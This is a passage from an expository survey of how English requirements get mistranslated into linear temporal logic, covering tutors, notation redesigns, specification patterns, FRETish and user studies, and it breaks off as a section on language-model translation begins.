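In English, "next" counts from the moment the light is on. Here X counts from state 0, so the formula accepts {} {} {r}, in which the light comes on and never goes off. Gordon attributes the error to narrative time, suggesting that the writer seems to have expected the formula's "now" to move to the red state, as it would in a story.

### "Until"

"Until" may or may not require the awaited event to happen. "The robot charges until its battery is full" becomes charge U full if the battery must fill up, and charge W full if it might not. A trace in which the robot charges forever because a faulty battery never fills satisfies only the version with W. Adding "though a faulty battery may never get there" to the English sentence doesn't contradict it, so the sentence is compatible with W.

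Charging may also have to stop once the battery is full, like the motor in the previous section, and the formula used there becomes charge U (full ∧ ¬charge). But this formula still accepts {charge} {charge, full} {full}, where charging stops one state late. To require that charging stops in the first state where the battery is full, the author needs

(charge ∧ ¬full) U (full ∧ ¬charge).

### "Whenever" and habitual sentences

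A habitual sentence describes something that happens repeatedly, while a one-time sentence describes a single occasion. English often uses the same words for both. "The door will open when you approach" could describe how an automatic door works or what will happen this afternoon.

In *The Linguistics of Programming*, Gordon applies this to a sentence about a train whose warning lights are on if it is arriving. The sentence translates to arrive → lights if it describes the present moment, and to G(arrive → lights) if it states a general rule. The trace {} {arrive} satisfies only the formula without G. Most people would hear a general rule, but the "always" is unstated, and logic courses teach students not to add anything the text leaves unstated. Students therefore have to learn that this particular implied meaning belongs in the formula.

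"Whenever" usually signals a habit, but not always. "Whenever the new map arrives, the robot restarts" may refer to one map that everyone is waiting for. The general rule is G(map → restart). If only the first arrival matters, the formula is

¬map W (map ∧ restart).

The trace {map, restart} {map} {} satisfies only this formula, because the robot does not restart when a second map arrives. *Mocking Temporal Logic* (Gordon, 2024) uses the same pattern to describe a stand-in for a software component. The stand-in answers its first call normally and reports an error on every later call.

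### Being on and turning on

"The blue light will turn on" might mean only that the light is on now or later, F b. It might also mean that the light changes from off to on, which engineers call a rising edge:

F(¬b ∧ X b).

If the light is on from the start and stays on, the trace is {b}, which satisfies F b but has no rising edge. When Greenman and colleagues used this wording and meant F b, some students wrote ¬b ∧ F b. That formula is stricter than requiring a rising edge. It requires the light to be off in state 0, so it rejects {b} {} {b}, where the light goes off and then turns on again.

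A condition that is already true at the start causes more trouble. Consider "Once the battery becomes low, the warning light is on." If only a change counts, the formula is

G((¬low ∧ X low) → X light).

If the requirement also covers a battery that starts low, the author has to add low → light. The trace {low} {} satisfies the first formula but violates the added one.

In HanforPL, "once R becomes satisfied" applies only when R changes from false to true. On four questions in which R was true from the start, only 11% to 17% of answers matched this meaning. Most participants seem to have assumed that R was false just before the diagram began. Experience with logic hardly helped on these questions, although it was a good predictor of the overall score. Between 78% and 97% of answers correctly treated "once" as covering every time R becomes true. FRETish, a structured form of English from NASA,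 uses "upon" for R becoming true and "whenever" for R being true.

### Gordon's reanalysis of the survey errors

In 2025, Gordon tested whether these features of English could explain the mistakes in Greenman and colleagues' first study. The reanalysis covers only the English-to-LTL answers from the last two rounds, because Greenman's team had reworded unclear prompts before then. For each wrong formula, Gordon checked whether it would make sense if the writer had taken an implied meaning differently or confused a habit with a single occasion.

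Gordon began without a fixed list of causes and discarded any that fitted only one answer. After a second review several weeks later, four remained: habitual readings, "and then", conditionals that shift the consequence later, and narrative time. The table shows how many mistakes these causes could explain, with the number involving a habitual reading in brackets.

| Requirement (shortened) | Researchers | Students |
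|---|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off in the next state and on in the one after | 2 (2) | 1 (1) |
| Red is on in exactly one state | 3 (2) | 4 (2) |
| Red cannot stay on for three states in a row | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 2 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then off for good | 4 (1) | 3 (3) |
| Total explained | 12 of 15 (8) | 12 of 25 (10) |

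In 23 of these 24 cases, by Gordon's count, the writer left out something the English implied. The figure for researchers may be slightly too high, because Gordon counts four explained mistakes for the last requirement but lists only two labels. The labels therefore support at most 10 of 15.

Most of the result depends on how one explains a missing G. Gordon gave the habitual label to every answer that Greenman and colleagues had marked as missing a G, and to one other answer. Seven of the 18 habitual labels are for the two requirements that begin with "whenever", which already signals a rule. A one-time reading is possible there, as with the map, but it seems at least as likely that the writer forgot the G.

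Gordon was the only coder and looked for explanations after seeing the errors. A label had to explain only part of a mistake, and Gordon did not test how often the same four causes would fit an arbitrary wrong formula. Gordon acknowledges that some of the mistakes may be slips. The survey also did not record participants' native languages, although implied meanings are among the hardest parts of a second language to learn. The reanalysis therefore shows that English is a plausible cause of many errors, but not how many it caused.

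### Misreading the English or misunderstanding the logic

A wrong formula may correctly express a misreading of the requirement, or it may fail to express a correct reading. The two explanations overlap because English can also distort how people read the logic. For example, someone who writes engine → G ¬engine to say that if the engine is on, it will be off from the next state onwards may have understood the requirement. Their mistake is to expect → to shift time forward as "if" does.

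If people misunderstand an operator, they should make the same error when there is no English to translate. The belief that U does not require its right side to ever be true fits this pattern, because it was common in the trace judgments and almost absent from the written formulas. English may still have contributed to the error, because the surveys spelled the operator "until".

Conversely, errors involving G were rare in the trace judgments and common in the written formulas. This suggests that few people believe every formula starts with an invisible "always". But the trace questions were not designed to reveal this belief, so the evidence is weak.

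A better experiment would give the same person three tasks. The participant would first judge traces against the English sentence, then write a formula, and finally judge the same traces against that formula. Suppose the requirement is that blue is on whenever red is, and the participant writes r → b, without G. The trace {} {r} distinguishes three causes:

- A participant who accepts the trace under the English sentence has read the sentence as a one-time statement.
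- One who rejects it under both the sentence and the formula has misunderstood the logic.
- One who rejects it under the sentence but sees that the formula accepts it has probably made a slip.

Researchers could also add "at all times" to the sentence for half of the participants. If that half left out the G less often than the others, the original English wording would be at least part of the cause. Neither Gordon nor Greenman and colleagues ran these comparisons.

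The HanforPL study covers the first task. Its participants wrote no logic, yet they got about a quarter of the answers wrong. However, the team chose many of the questions because they expected the wording to cause trouble. An answer also counted as wrong whenever it disagreed with the formal meaning that HanforPL's designers had chosen, and for a phrase like "holds afterwards" that meaning is only one of several reasonable readings.

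Later work suggests that a dictionary from English words to operators would not be enough. Rashidian and Brunswicker (2025), in *Merging Two Grammar Worlds*, wrote 17 rules that map grammatical patterns to STL, such as "always" to G and an "until" clause to U. They tested the rules on 7,002 technical requirements that already had formulas. The rules matched part of nearly every sentence but produced the expected formula for only 54%. On 100 sentences from narrative texts, they got one right. The right operator often depended on the rest of the sentence.

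Rashidian and Brunswicker also report an average similarity of 97% between the generated and expected formulas for the technical requirements. This is limited evidence that the formulas are correct, because a formula with a missing G looks very similar to the correct one.

### Questions for whoever wrote the requirement

An author can ask these questions before writing the formula, ideally with a concrete run for each possible answer:

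- Does this apply once, or every time the situation comes up?
- If two things must happen, does their order matter?
- Must the response come at the same moment as the trigger, in the next step, or just at some later time?
- How long must the response last, and may it also happen without the trigger?
- Does "next" mean the next step or the next event of that kind, and from when do we count?
- Might the event after "until" never happen? If it does happen, must the earlier activity stop at once?
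- If the condition is already true when the system starts, does that count as "turning on" or "becoming" true?

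## Training authors and redesigning operators

An author who knows exactly what a requirement means can still drop an operator or choose the wrong one. Teachers can try to correct the beliefs behind such errors, and language designers can try to make the errors harder to write. So far there is little evidence that either approach leads to fewer wrong formulas.

### How the LTL Tutor makes a question

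The LTL Tutor is a free website for people who have had a lecture or two on LTL and need practice. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues built it around the surveys' catalogue of misconceptions and describe it in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

Each question starts with a seed formula, which a program generates at random from at most four propositions. Suppose the seed is

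G(e → F h),

where e means that a train's engine is on and h that its headlight is on. In one type of question, the tutor translates the seed into English: whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later. The learner picks the matching formula from a list.

The wrong answers could come from random changes to the seed, such as replacing → with ∧. Prasad and colleagues argue that few learners would choose G(e ∧ F h), because nothing in the sentence suggests "and", and that the choice would reveal little about what they were thinking. The tutor instead uses rewrite rules that each imitate a known misconception. Here are three of them applied to the seed:

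| Error imitated | Rule | Wrong answer | Trace that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing G | G α becomes α | e → F h | {} {e}: the seed rejects it, the wrong answer accepts it |
| Missing F | F α becomes α | G(e → h) | {e} {h}: the seed accepts it, the wrong answer rejects it |
| Wrong operator | G α becomes F α | F(e → h) | {e} {}: the seed rejects it, the wrong answer accepts it |

Strictly, the last rule gives F(e → F h), but the simpler formula in the paper is equivalent. Both fail only if the engine stays on forever and the headlight never comes on.

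In the other type of question, the student sees a formula and decides whether a trace satisfies it, or which of several traces does. The tutor takes its wrong traces from runs that the rewritten formulas accept. Prasad and colleagues also use rewritten formulas like these in PICK, a tool for choosing between candidate formulas.

### From a wrong answer to a misconception

When a learner picks the wrong formula, the tutor shows how it relates to the correct one and gives a trace that shows why the learner's choice is wrong. After a wrong answer about a trace, the tutor shows the formula that produced the trace next to the correct formula. The learner can then step through the trace and see which parts of the correct formula are true in each state.

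A single wrong answer may only be a misclick, so the tutor keeps a running score of how likely each misconception is. All the scores start out equal. Each wrong answer raises the score of any misconception linked to it, and recent mistakes count for more than old ones. In the published description, correct answers do not lower a score. The scores influence the next seeds, so someone who seems to have trouble with G gets more formulas that contain it.

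Once a learner has given at least five wrong answers, the tutor shows a refutation text, which states the learner's most likely misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives an example. In a 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues showed the text for people who think that x U y requires x to become false when y becomes true. It explains that x can be true or false at that point, and ends with a trace that satisfies the formula.

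Greenman and colleagues note that refutation texts have worked in some subjects but not others. They also doubt that direct instruction alone can overcome misconceptions, which is a reason to give learners exercises as well as explanations.

### What the rewrite rules miss

The tutor can only recognise errors that its rules produce, and the published rules cover U poorly. The rule for people who believe that α U β does not require β to happen turns the formula into (α U β) ∧ F β. People with this belief do write such formulas, but the result is equivalent to the original, so it can't serve as a wrong answer. Replacing U with W would work better because it would produce traces such as {r} for r U b, which only someone with this belief should accept.

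One mistaken belief is that the left side of U must become false when the right side becomes true. The rule for this belief applies only if the seed contains a subformula of the form α U (¬α ∧ β), which is rare in random formulas.

There is also no rule for a wrong "and", "or" or "if". Errors with these connectives or with the propositions themselves were the second most common specific kind in the US course that Greenman and colleagues surveyed for their second study, with 57 labels, compared with 68 for errors involving G. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue may be incomplete, and suggest offering some of the random changes they had rejected to see whether learners choose them.

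Researchers could also derive the rules from students' answers. In *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026) gave a language model pairs of wrong and correct formulas and asked it for rewrites that turn one into the other. An algorithm then checked how many pairs each rewrite explained. For propositional logic, the rewrites explained 84% of 6,106 pairs, compared with 72% for a handmade list. For CTL, a temporal logic about branching futures, they explained only 36% of 7,210 pairs.

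Killich and colleagues did not test LTL, but the CTL result suggests that simple rewrites may capture temporal errors less well. A person also has to review the rewrites, because a rewrite can fit many answers without matching anything students believe.

### Usage and evidence of improvement

By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions on the site and got 530 of them (23.4%) wrong. Prasad and colleagues list the three misconceptions that the wrong answers most often matched:

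- **Assuming a G that is not there (28.7%).** For example, a learner expects G(x → y) to behave like G(x → G y).
- **Taking a formula to be stronger than it is (23.6%).** The paper's example is expecting F x to behave like (¬x) U x, but those two formulas are equivalent.
- **Confusing which states F, G or U applies to (19.3%).** For example, a learner expects (G x) U y to behave like x U y.

These figures cannot be compared with the survey results, because choosing a formula from a list is a different task from writing one, and the tutor gives people more of the operators they find difficult. The ranking also depends on which wrong answers the rules can generate, so the absence of the two wrong beliefs about U from the top three is only weak evidence that they are rare.

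The average user answered about nine questions and got two wrong. The refutation texts appear only after five wrong answers, so at most 106 of the 254 users saw one.

The 2025 paper does not report whether users improved. In the 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues addressed this by modelling the probability of a correct answer based on who the student is, how difficult the formula is and how many questions the student has answered. Including the student matters because better students might answer more questions.

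However, the talk describes no control group. If people do better after answering more questions, the cause could be their course or growing familiarity with the site. The model also covers only answers given in the tutor, not formulas written from scratch. A better test would randomly assign learners to the tutor or to the same questions without feedback, then ask everyone to write formulas for new requirements.

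A related tutor on how programming languages behave "appears to improve understanding", according to its abstract in the SPLASH 2024 conference programme.

### Misleading keywords and spaces

Some errors come from the notation. Electrum, which adds temporal operators to the modelling language Alloy, uses the keyword `after` for X. One student translated the blinking-light requirement as

`always (Red after (not Red) and (not Red) after Red)`.

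The student used `after` to connect two conditions, but in Electrum it applies only to the condition that follows it, and the space before it counts as an "and". The formula therefore means

G(r ∧ X ¬r ∧ ¬r ∧ X r).

No trace satisfies this, because red would have to be on and off in the same state. Other formulas with the same mistake are harder to catch because they are satisfiable. For example, `light after dock` sounds as if the robot docks first and then its light comes on, but in Electrum it means light ∧ X dock, which reverses the order.

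Greenman's team changed the keyword `after` to `next_state` in Forge, a teaching tool based on Alloy. According to Forge's documentation, "after" does not suggest that something happens immediately. Alloy 6 and Electrum still use `after`.

Greenman and colleagues write that their data suggest the new name is an improvement, but the evidence is weak. Few students were surveyed from the class that used it, and they got the same share of written formulas wrong as the earlier class, though the new name may have prevented one kind of error.

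The team also asked Alloy's board to restrict the implicit "and". Because the operator is convenient in long specifications with one condition per line, the board agreed to keep it at line breaks and remove it elsewhere. The student's formula would then cause a syntax error. But line breaks would affect a formula's meaning, whereas the Alloy language reference in *Software Abstractions* treats them like any other space. The change also wouldn't help a student who starts a new line before `after`.

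### Operators for "and then" and "the first time"

In the first survey, 13 formulas applied the right side of an implication one state too early, and four had the same error with ∧. Greenman and colleagues see this as support for an existing operator in PSL, a standard language for specifying hardware.

The operator is called suffix implication. Its left side is a pattern of states, and whenever the pattern occurs, the right side has to hold from the end of the pattern. *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, by Eisner and Fisman, defines a version in which the right side starts in the pattern's last state. PSL also has a version that starts one state later, written `|=>` in the University of Cambridge's *PSL* notes. Greenman and colleagues argue that the later start matches what people expect from "if", and suggest a similar operator for "and".

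A new operator can also cause new errors. Teaching slides from Chalmers, a Swedish university, list confusion between ordinary and suffix implication as a common mistake in PSL. Suppose a request followed by an acknowledgement should trigger a start signal. Ordinary implication requires the start signal in the same state as the request, while suffix implication requires it in the same state as the acknowledgement, or one state later with `|=>`.

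To express "red is on in exactly one state", Greenman and colleagues propose adding the eager F that some participants seemed to expect. PSL and its relative SVA already have a similar "goto" operator, written r[→], which matches any number of states without r followed by one with r. A suffix implication with r[→] on the left and X G ¬r on the right comes close to the requirement, but it also accepts a trace where red never comes on, because an implication holds if the pattern on its left never occurs. Eisner and Fisman define a companion operator that requires the pattern to occur, which gives the right formula.

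Their own chapter shows how easy it is to change the meaning when switching notation. For the requirement that the first acknowledgement after every request is followed by a grant, they give this LTL formula:

G(req → X(¬ack U (ack ∧ X gnt))).

They then offer a shorter version that uses goto and suffix implication, but by the chapter's definitions it is not equivalent to the LTL formula. The trace {req} {}, in which no acknowledgement ever comes, violates the LTL formula but satisfies the shorter version. The LTL formula also requires the grant one state after the acknowledgement, while the shorter version requires it in the same state.

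Greenman and colleagues also suggest letting authors name a state and refer back to it, though they don't propose a syntax. In (¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r), for example, a name could make both halves refer to the same red state.

Forge's documentation describes a related problem. An author may want to name a counter's current value and then require the counter to be one higher in the next state. But Forge replaces the name with the expression it stands for, so the formula requires the counter to be one higher than itself.

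PSL and SVA have local variables for storing values in this way, but defining them was difficult. Eisner and Fisman report that an early attempt broke one of the logic's basic laws. They warn that when such a law fails, formulas that look equivalent may not be, and tools that rely on the law can give wrong results.

### Which changes people have tried

| Change | Status | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
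| `after` renamed `next_state` | In use in Forge | A later class used it, without a controlled comparison |
| Implicit "and" only at line breaks | Agreed by Alloy's board | Errors under the old rule, but no test of the new one |
| Suffix implication | In use in PSL and SVA | Survey errors in LTL that it might prevent, but no comparison of error rates |
| Suffix version of "and" | Proposed | Four survey answers that it might have prevented |
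| Eager "eventually" | Proposed, with similar operators in PSL and SVA | Survey errors that it might prevent, but no test |
| Named states | Proposed | Survey errors that they might prevent, but no test |

The committee behind PSL and SVA asked hardware engineers what they needed to express more easily, which is a different question from whether engineers would write the new formulas correctly. Greenman and colleagues similarly criticize the designers of Sugar, the IBM language from which PSL grew, for calling it easy and intuitive without rigorous evidence.

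### What each remedy can prevent

Training can address errors that a language can't reject. For example, low → F dock is a legal formula and sometimes the right one, so a tool can't treat the missing G as a syntax error. None of the language changes above addresses this error, which was the most common one when people wrote formulas. Training also helps people read specifications in any notation, including old ones.

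But training helps only people who take it, and even they can make slips or misread the English. It also may not work, since an attempt to train people to validate STL specifications failed.

A change to the language protects everyone who uses the tool, trained or not. It works best when the error is visible in the syntax, as when someone puts `after` between two conditions. New operators offer less protection, because authors have to know when to use them and the old ones remain available. For example, someone who writes F without noticing that the first occurrence matters won't benefit from an eager "eventually".

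Confusion between U and W might need both training and redesigned operators. Eisner and Fisman describe a notation in which a pattern marked with an exclamation mark must be completed, while an unmarked one may stay incomplete forever. This makes the choice visible, but an author still has to learn what the mark means and find out whether the awaited event is guaranteed to happen.

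## Writing requirements in structured English

An author who keeps confusing U with W could fill in sentence forms instead of writing operators. "Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually docks" has the same form as "whenever a client sends a request, the server eventually replies". If an expert writes the formula for that form once, other people only have to choose the form and fill in the blanks. They can't forget the G or the F because the formula already includes them.

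### Patterns and scopes

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett set out the best-known collection of such forms in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). The writer of a requirement chooses a pattern, which describes what must happen, and a scope, which is the part of the trace where it must happen. The formulas below follow the Specification Patterns project's online catalogue, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, and apply to the whole trace.

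| Pattern | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never holds | G ¬P |
| Universality | P always holds | G P |
| Existence | P holds at some point | F P |
| Bounded existence | P holds during at most *k* separate stretches | for *k* = 1: ¬P W (P W G ¬P) |
| Precedence | P cannot hold before S has held | ¬P W S |
| Response | Whenever P holds, S holds then or later | G(P → F S) |

Two more patterns extend precedence and response to sequences of events. The scope can be the whole trace or the part before R, after Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. It includes the state where it starts but not the state where it ends.

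The robot's requirement, G(low → F dock), is a response over the whole trace. Now suppose the robot makes delivery rounds, and its owner wants it to dock before the end of any round in which its battery runs low. The pattern is still response, but the scope is "between leave and return", and the catalogue gives

G((leave ∧ ¬return ∧ F return) → ((low → (¬return U (dock ∧ ¬return))) U return)).

The part before the main arrow is true at the start of each round that eventually ends. The last U applies the requirement to every state before the return, and the inner U requires the robot to dock before the return. The trace {leave} {low} {return} {dock} satisfies G(low → F dock) but violates this formula because the robot docks after the return.

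Bounded existence is even harder to read in LTL. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. The LTL formula for this requirement has five nested untils, but an author who uses the patterns only has to choose "at most twice" and "between call and open".

### How often the patterns fit

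Dwyer and colleagues tested whether a short list of patterns would be enough by collecting 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers and student projects. They matched 511 (92%) to a pattern. The response, universality and absence patterns made up about four-fifths of the collection, and about four-fifths of the specifications applied to the whole trace.

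The 92% figure is generous. The team did the matching itself and added variants for specifications that almost fitted, such as 41 responses that forbid some other event between the trigger and the response. It also counted 13 formulas for "infinitely often P" as uses of the universality pattern, although anyone using the pattern this way would still have to write a temporal formula to fill in its blank. More than half of the collection came from the team, its collaborators and its students.

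About ten specifications were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its English description or made no sense. The team was classifying formulas and not looking for mistakes, so there may have been more.

The patterns may also change what people specify. Among specifications by the team and its associates, 5% of the 165 written before the patterns existed had a scope narrower than the whole trace, compared with 33% of the 139 written afterwards. All 139 later specifications matched a pattern. The patterns may have helped people express more complex requirements, or people may have stopped writing requirements that didn't fit. Dwyer and colleagues believed that patterns would make specifications more accurate, but acknowledged that only experiments with people could settle this.

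### How FRET builds a formula

FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is NASA's open-source editor for FRETish. Each FRETish sentence has up to six fields in a fixed order.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | When the requirement applies, such as during, outside, before or after a mode of operation. Without a scope, it applies throughout. An "only" version also forbids the behaviour at other times. |
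| Condition (optional) | What triggers the requirement, introduced by a word such as `upon` or `whenever` |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply, which does not affect the formula |
| `shall` | Always the same word |
| Timing (optional) | How soon the response must come, or how long it must last |
| Response | What must be true |

The robot's requirement becomes

`whenever low the robot shall eventually satisfy dock`.

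FRET first uses the scope to find the intervals in which the requirement applies. This sentence has no scope, so the interval is the whole trace. The condition then selects the trigger states within each interval, here every state where the battery is low. Finally, the timing determines where the response must hold relative to each trigger. The result is G(low → F dock).

With `upon` in place of `whenever`, only the moment when the battery becomes low is a trigger. FRET also counts a battery that is already low when the scope begins, so the formula is equivalent to

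(low → F dock) ∧ G((¬low ∧ X low) → X F dock).

Suppose the robot docks once but its charger is broken, giving the trace {low} {low, dock} {low}. The `upon` version accepts this trace because the battery became low only once and the robot docked after that. The `whenever` version rejects it because the battery is still low in the last state and the robot never docks again. In *Events in Property Patterns*, Chechik and Păun add the same distinction to Dwyer's patterns by treating a change in a variable's value as an event.

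The timing field has ten options:

| Timing | When the response must hold, counting from the trigger |
|---|---|
| `immediately` | In the same state |
| `at the next timepoint` | In the next state |
| `eventually` | In the same state or a later one |
| `always`, `never` | In every state from then on, or in none |
| `within` *n* ticks, `for` *n* ticks | At least once during that time, or throughout it |
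| `after` *n* ticks | Once that time has passed, and not sooner |
| `until` p, `before` p | Throughout the time up to p, or at some point before p |

The scope limits these timings. If the robot's sentence starts with `while delivering`, the robot has to dock before it stops delivering. The trace {delivering, low} {} {dock} therefore satisfies the original sentence but violates the one with the scope. An author who adds a scope to make a requirement apply less often may also give it a deadline.

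An earlier version of FRET had 160 templates, one for each combination of eight scopes (counting no scope as one), ten timings, and the presence or absence of a condition.

### Checking the translation

People who use templates because they don't read logic are unlikely to notice a mistake in a template's formula. The online catalogue contains at least two such mistakes.

One is in the pattern that requires each P to be followed by S and then T. Over the whole trace, its formula is G(P → F(S ∧ X F T)). With the scope "after Q", it becomes

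G(Q → G(P → (S ∧ X F T))).

This version lacks the F before S. Suppose that, after the robot is switched on, every call must lead to an arrival and then a departure. The trace {on} {call} {arrive} {depart} {} meets this requirement but violates the formula, which requires the robot to arrive in the same state as the call.

The other mistake is in "S precedes P after Q", which the catalogue translates as

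G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬P W S)).

The scope should start at the first Q, but F lets it start at any Q. If a robot that has left the depot must scan a parcel before picking it up, the formula accepts {leave} {pickup} {leave} {}, even though the robot picks up a parcel without ever scanning anything. People made the same mistake in the LTL surveys when they used F to describe the only state in which a light is on.

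FRET's developers tested the formula generated from each template against the intended meaning on many traces. FRET also produces a version that looks back at earlier states, which is useful for monitoring a running system, and the developers proved it equivalent to the version that looks forward. In *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) gave FRETish a separate mathematical definition and used a theorem prover to show that FRET's formulas match it.

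For the templates it covers, the proof rules out errors like the two in the catalogue. It can't show that an author who writes `upon` wants a requirement that applies only when something changes.

### EARS and pattern grammars

Engineers at Rolls-Royce developed EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. It has a few sentence forms, such as "While *state*, the *system* shall *response*" and "When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response*". The response is written in ordinary English, so "When the battery is low, the robot shall dock" is valid EARS even though it doesn't specify how soon the robot must dock.

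Other researchers have turned Dwyer's patterns into grammars, which let people write requirements as complete English sentences instead of looking up formulas. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar that adds time limits and new patterns. HanforPL is a language of the same kind, and readers in the study by Henkel and colleagues misunderstood many of its sentences.

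| | What it can express | Formal meaning | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EARS | Triggers, states, optional features and unwanted events, with any response that English can describe | None | Needs only a text editor |
| Dwyer's patterns | Eight patterns in five scopes | A formula for each combination, in several logics | An online catalogue |
| Pattern grammars | The patterns as sentences, some with time limits or probabilities | A formula for each sentence | Software that translates sentences |
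| FRETish | Scopes, triggers and ten timings, including time limits | Formulas that look forward and back, with a proof that they match the language's definition | An editor with diagrams, simulation, and export to model checkers and monitors |

EARS fits the widest range of requirements because it requires the writer to specify the least. It would accept "the robot shall deliver the parcel and recharge" even though the order is unspecified. FRETish requires the writer to specify more, and its range is still growing. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends it to requirements about probabilities.

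### Do templates lead to better specifications?

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language* (2019), Czepa, Amiri and colleagues ran the kind of experiment Dwyer and colleagues had called for. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students at the University of Vienna to write rules in LTL, Dwyer's patterns or EPL. EPL is a query language for event streams, in which an author lists the event sequences that satisfy or violate a rule.

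The students received learning material a week in advance and could bring notes. They had 90 minutes to formalize five rules on paper. One rule required a certified renovator to be present during all cleaning once someone had identified lead contamination. Three authors graded each answer separately for syntax and meaning, and discussed large disagreements. The table shows the average score for meaning, excluding eight students.

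| Group | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| 62 master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| 59 students from either group with at least a year's industry experience | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Pattern users clearly outscored LTL users in every group. Among bachelor's students, a randomly chosen pattern user had an 84% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen LTL user. But pattern users lost about half the marks for meaning. EPL users scored about as well as pattern users among master's students and those with industry experience, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding LTL rather than from using templates.

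Students who used patterns still made syntax errors, scoring an average of 69% for syntax in the bachelor's course and 65% in the master's course. Software such as FRET would have rejected malformed sentences, so a test on paper probably understates the benefit of templates. Another weakness is that the graders, who had predicted that patterns would do best, could see which language each student had used.

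Bachelor's students using patterns were more confident in their answers than those using LTL. But confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy. In the master's course, students in the LTL group agreed that their answer was correct in 46% of their ratings, while their average score for meaning was 31%.

Experiments on reading gave a similar ranking. Czepa and Zdun's *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* reports two earlier experiments with 216 participants in total. Participants saw a specification and a trace and judged whether a given verdict was correct. They understood patterns best, then EPL, then LTL. Experience made no major difference.

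A real specification contains many rules, and a reader who understands each one separately may still not understand them together. Declare is a graphical language for business processes whose symbols stand for temporal rules, many of them similar to Dwyer's patterns. In *Understanding Declare models*, Haisjackl, Barba and colleagues (2014) asked people to think aloud while describing the processes in Declare models. Most participants coped well with single rules but struggled with combinations. They also had trouble with symbols that look like those in ordinary flowcharts but mean something else.

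Two rules can together imply a requirement that neither implies alone. Suppose one rule requires the robot to deliver a parcel at some point, F deliver, and another forbids it to deliver before loading, ¬deliver W load. Together they require the robot to load. Structured English makes each rule easier to read, but a reader still has to work out what the rules imply together.

### Choosing the wrong template

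Templates guard against a missing G, but writers can still make some of the other errors from the LTL surveys by choosing the wrong one of two similar templates.

In the delivery-round example, the scope "between leave and return" applies only if the robot returns. The trace {leave} {low} {}, in which the robot leaves, runs low and never comes back, therefore satisfies the formula. The scope "after leave until return" would catch this failure because its formula has W in place of the last U. The author still has to choose between U and W, but now does so by choosing between two English phrases.

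The requirement that a red light be on in exactly one state is also still a trap. An author might combine existence with "at most once", which gives

F r ∧ (¬r W (r W G ¬r)).

This formula accepts {r} {r} {}, where the light is on for two states, because bounded existence counts separate stretches of time and not states.

Writers can also make mistakes in FRETish. To require a warning light whenever the battery is low, someone might write `if low the robot shall always satisfy light`. In FRET, `if` means the same as `upon`, and `always` means from the trigger onwards, so the light must stay on forever after the battery is first low, even after the battery is charged. The sentence should use `whenever` and `immediately` instead.

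In *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*, Mondragon and Salamah describe a direct test of this choice. After a 30-minute tutorial, students, researchers and instructors at three US universities chose a pattern and a scope for ten English requirements. They used Dwyer's catalogue for half of the requirements and Prospec, a tool that guides the choice with questions and diagrams, for the rest.

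One requirement was that all of a list's elements must be removed before the list can be deleted. The researchers' answer was absence of deletion, scoped from when the list is non-empty until it is empty. The word "before" suggests precedence, ¬deleted W empty, but that formula accepts the trace {empty} {} {deleted}, in which the list starts empty, gains elements and is deleted with the elements still in it. Six people chose precedence with a "before" scope, which needs three propositions, although the requirement has only two.

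Even the answer key seems to contain a wrong choice. Another requirement was for a paging process to run when free memory is between 1 and 2 MB. The key requires paging to run after free memory drops below 2 MB until free memory is 1 MB or less. Under the key, the process must keep running even if free memory recovers to 3 MB, which the English doesn't require. The researchers had tested their answers against sample cases and found no counterexample.

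A single requirement can have many reasonable versions in structured English. Mendoza and colleagues built a tool that has language models write structured English instead of formulas. They asked three experts to list every plausible FRETish version of each of 182 real requirements. Some requirements had only one version, but one had 64. The experts were looking for as many readings as possible, so an ordinary author would probably consider fewer and might overlook the one the requirement's writer meant.

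### Requirements that fit no template

Dwyer and colleagues could not match 44 of their 555 specifications to any pattern. Mendoza and colleagues' results can't provide a newer figure, because every requirement they tested had at least one plausible version in structured English.

A requirement that almost fits can be more dangerous than one that clearly doesn't, because the author may change its meaning to make it fit. Suppose the robot may come and go for a while but must eventually stay at its dock for good, which is F G dock. A basic FRETish sentence has only one timing, so it can't combine `eventually` with `always`. The author might write two sentences instead:

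`the robot shall eventually satisfy dock`

`upon dock the robot shall always satisfy dock`

Together, these forbid the robot from leaving after its first visit. They reject {dock} {} {dock}, even though the robot leaves once, comes back and stays, as the owner wanted. For such a requirement, the author needs either a hand-written formula or a new template from someone who knows the logic.

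## Using a language model to write the formula

An author who finds no fitting template can ask a large language model to translate the English sentence, however worded, into LTL. The best models of late 2026 translate most short robot commands correctly, but their wrong formulas are usually syntactically valid, so a parser rarely catches them.

### From free text to LTL

The simplest method is a single prompt containing the requirement, perhaps with some rules and worked examples. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave the model two examples and asked it for a short explanation linking each phrase to part of the formula.

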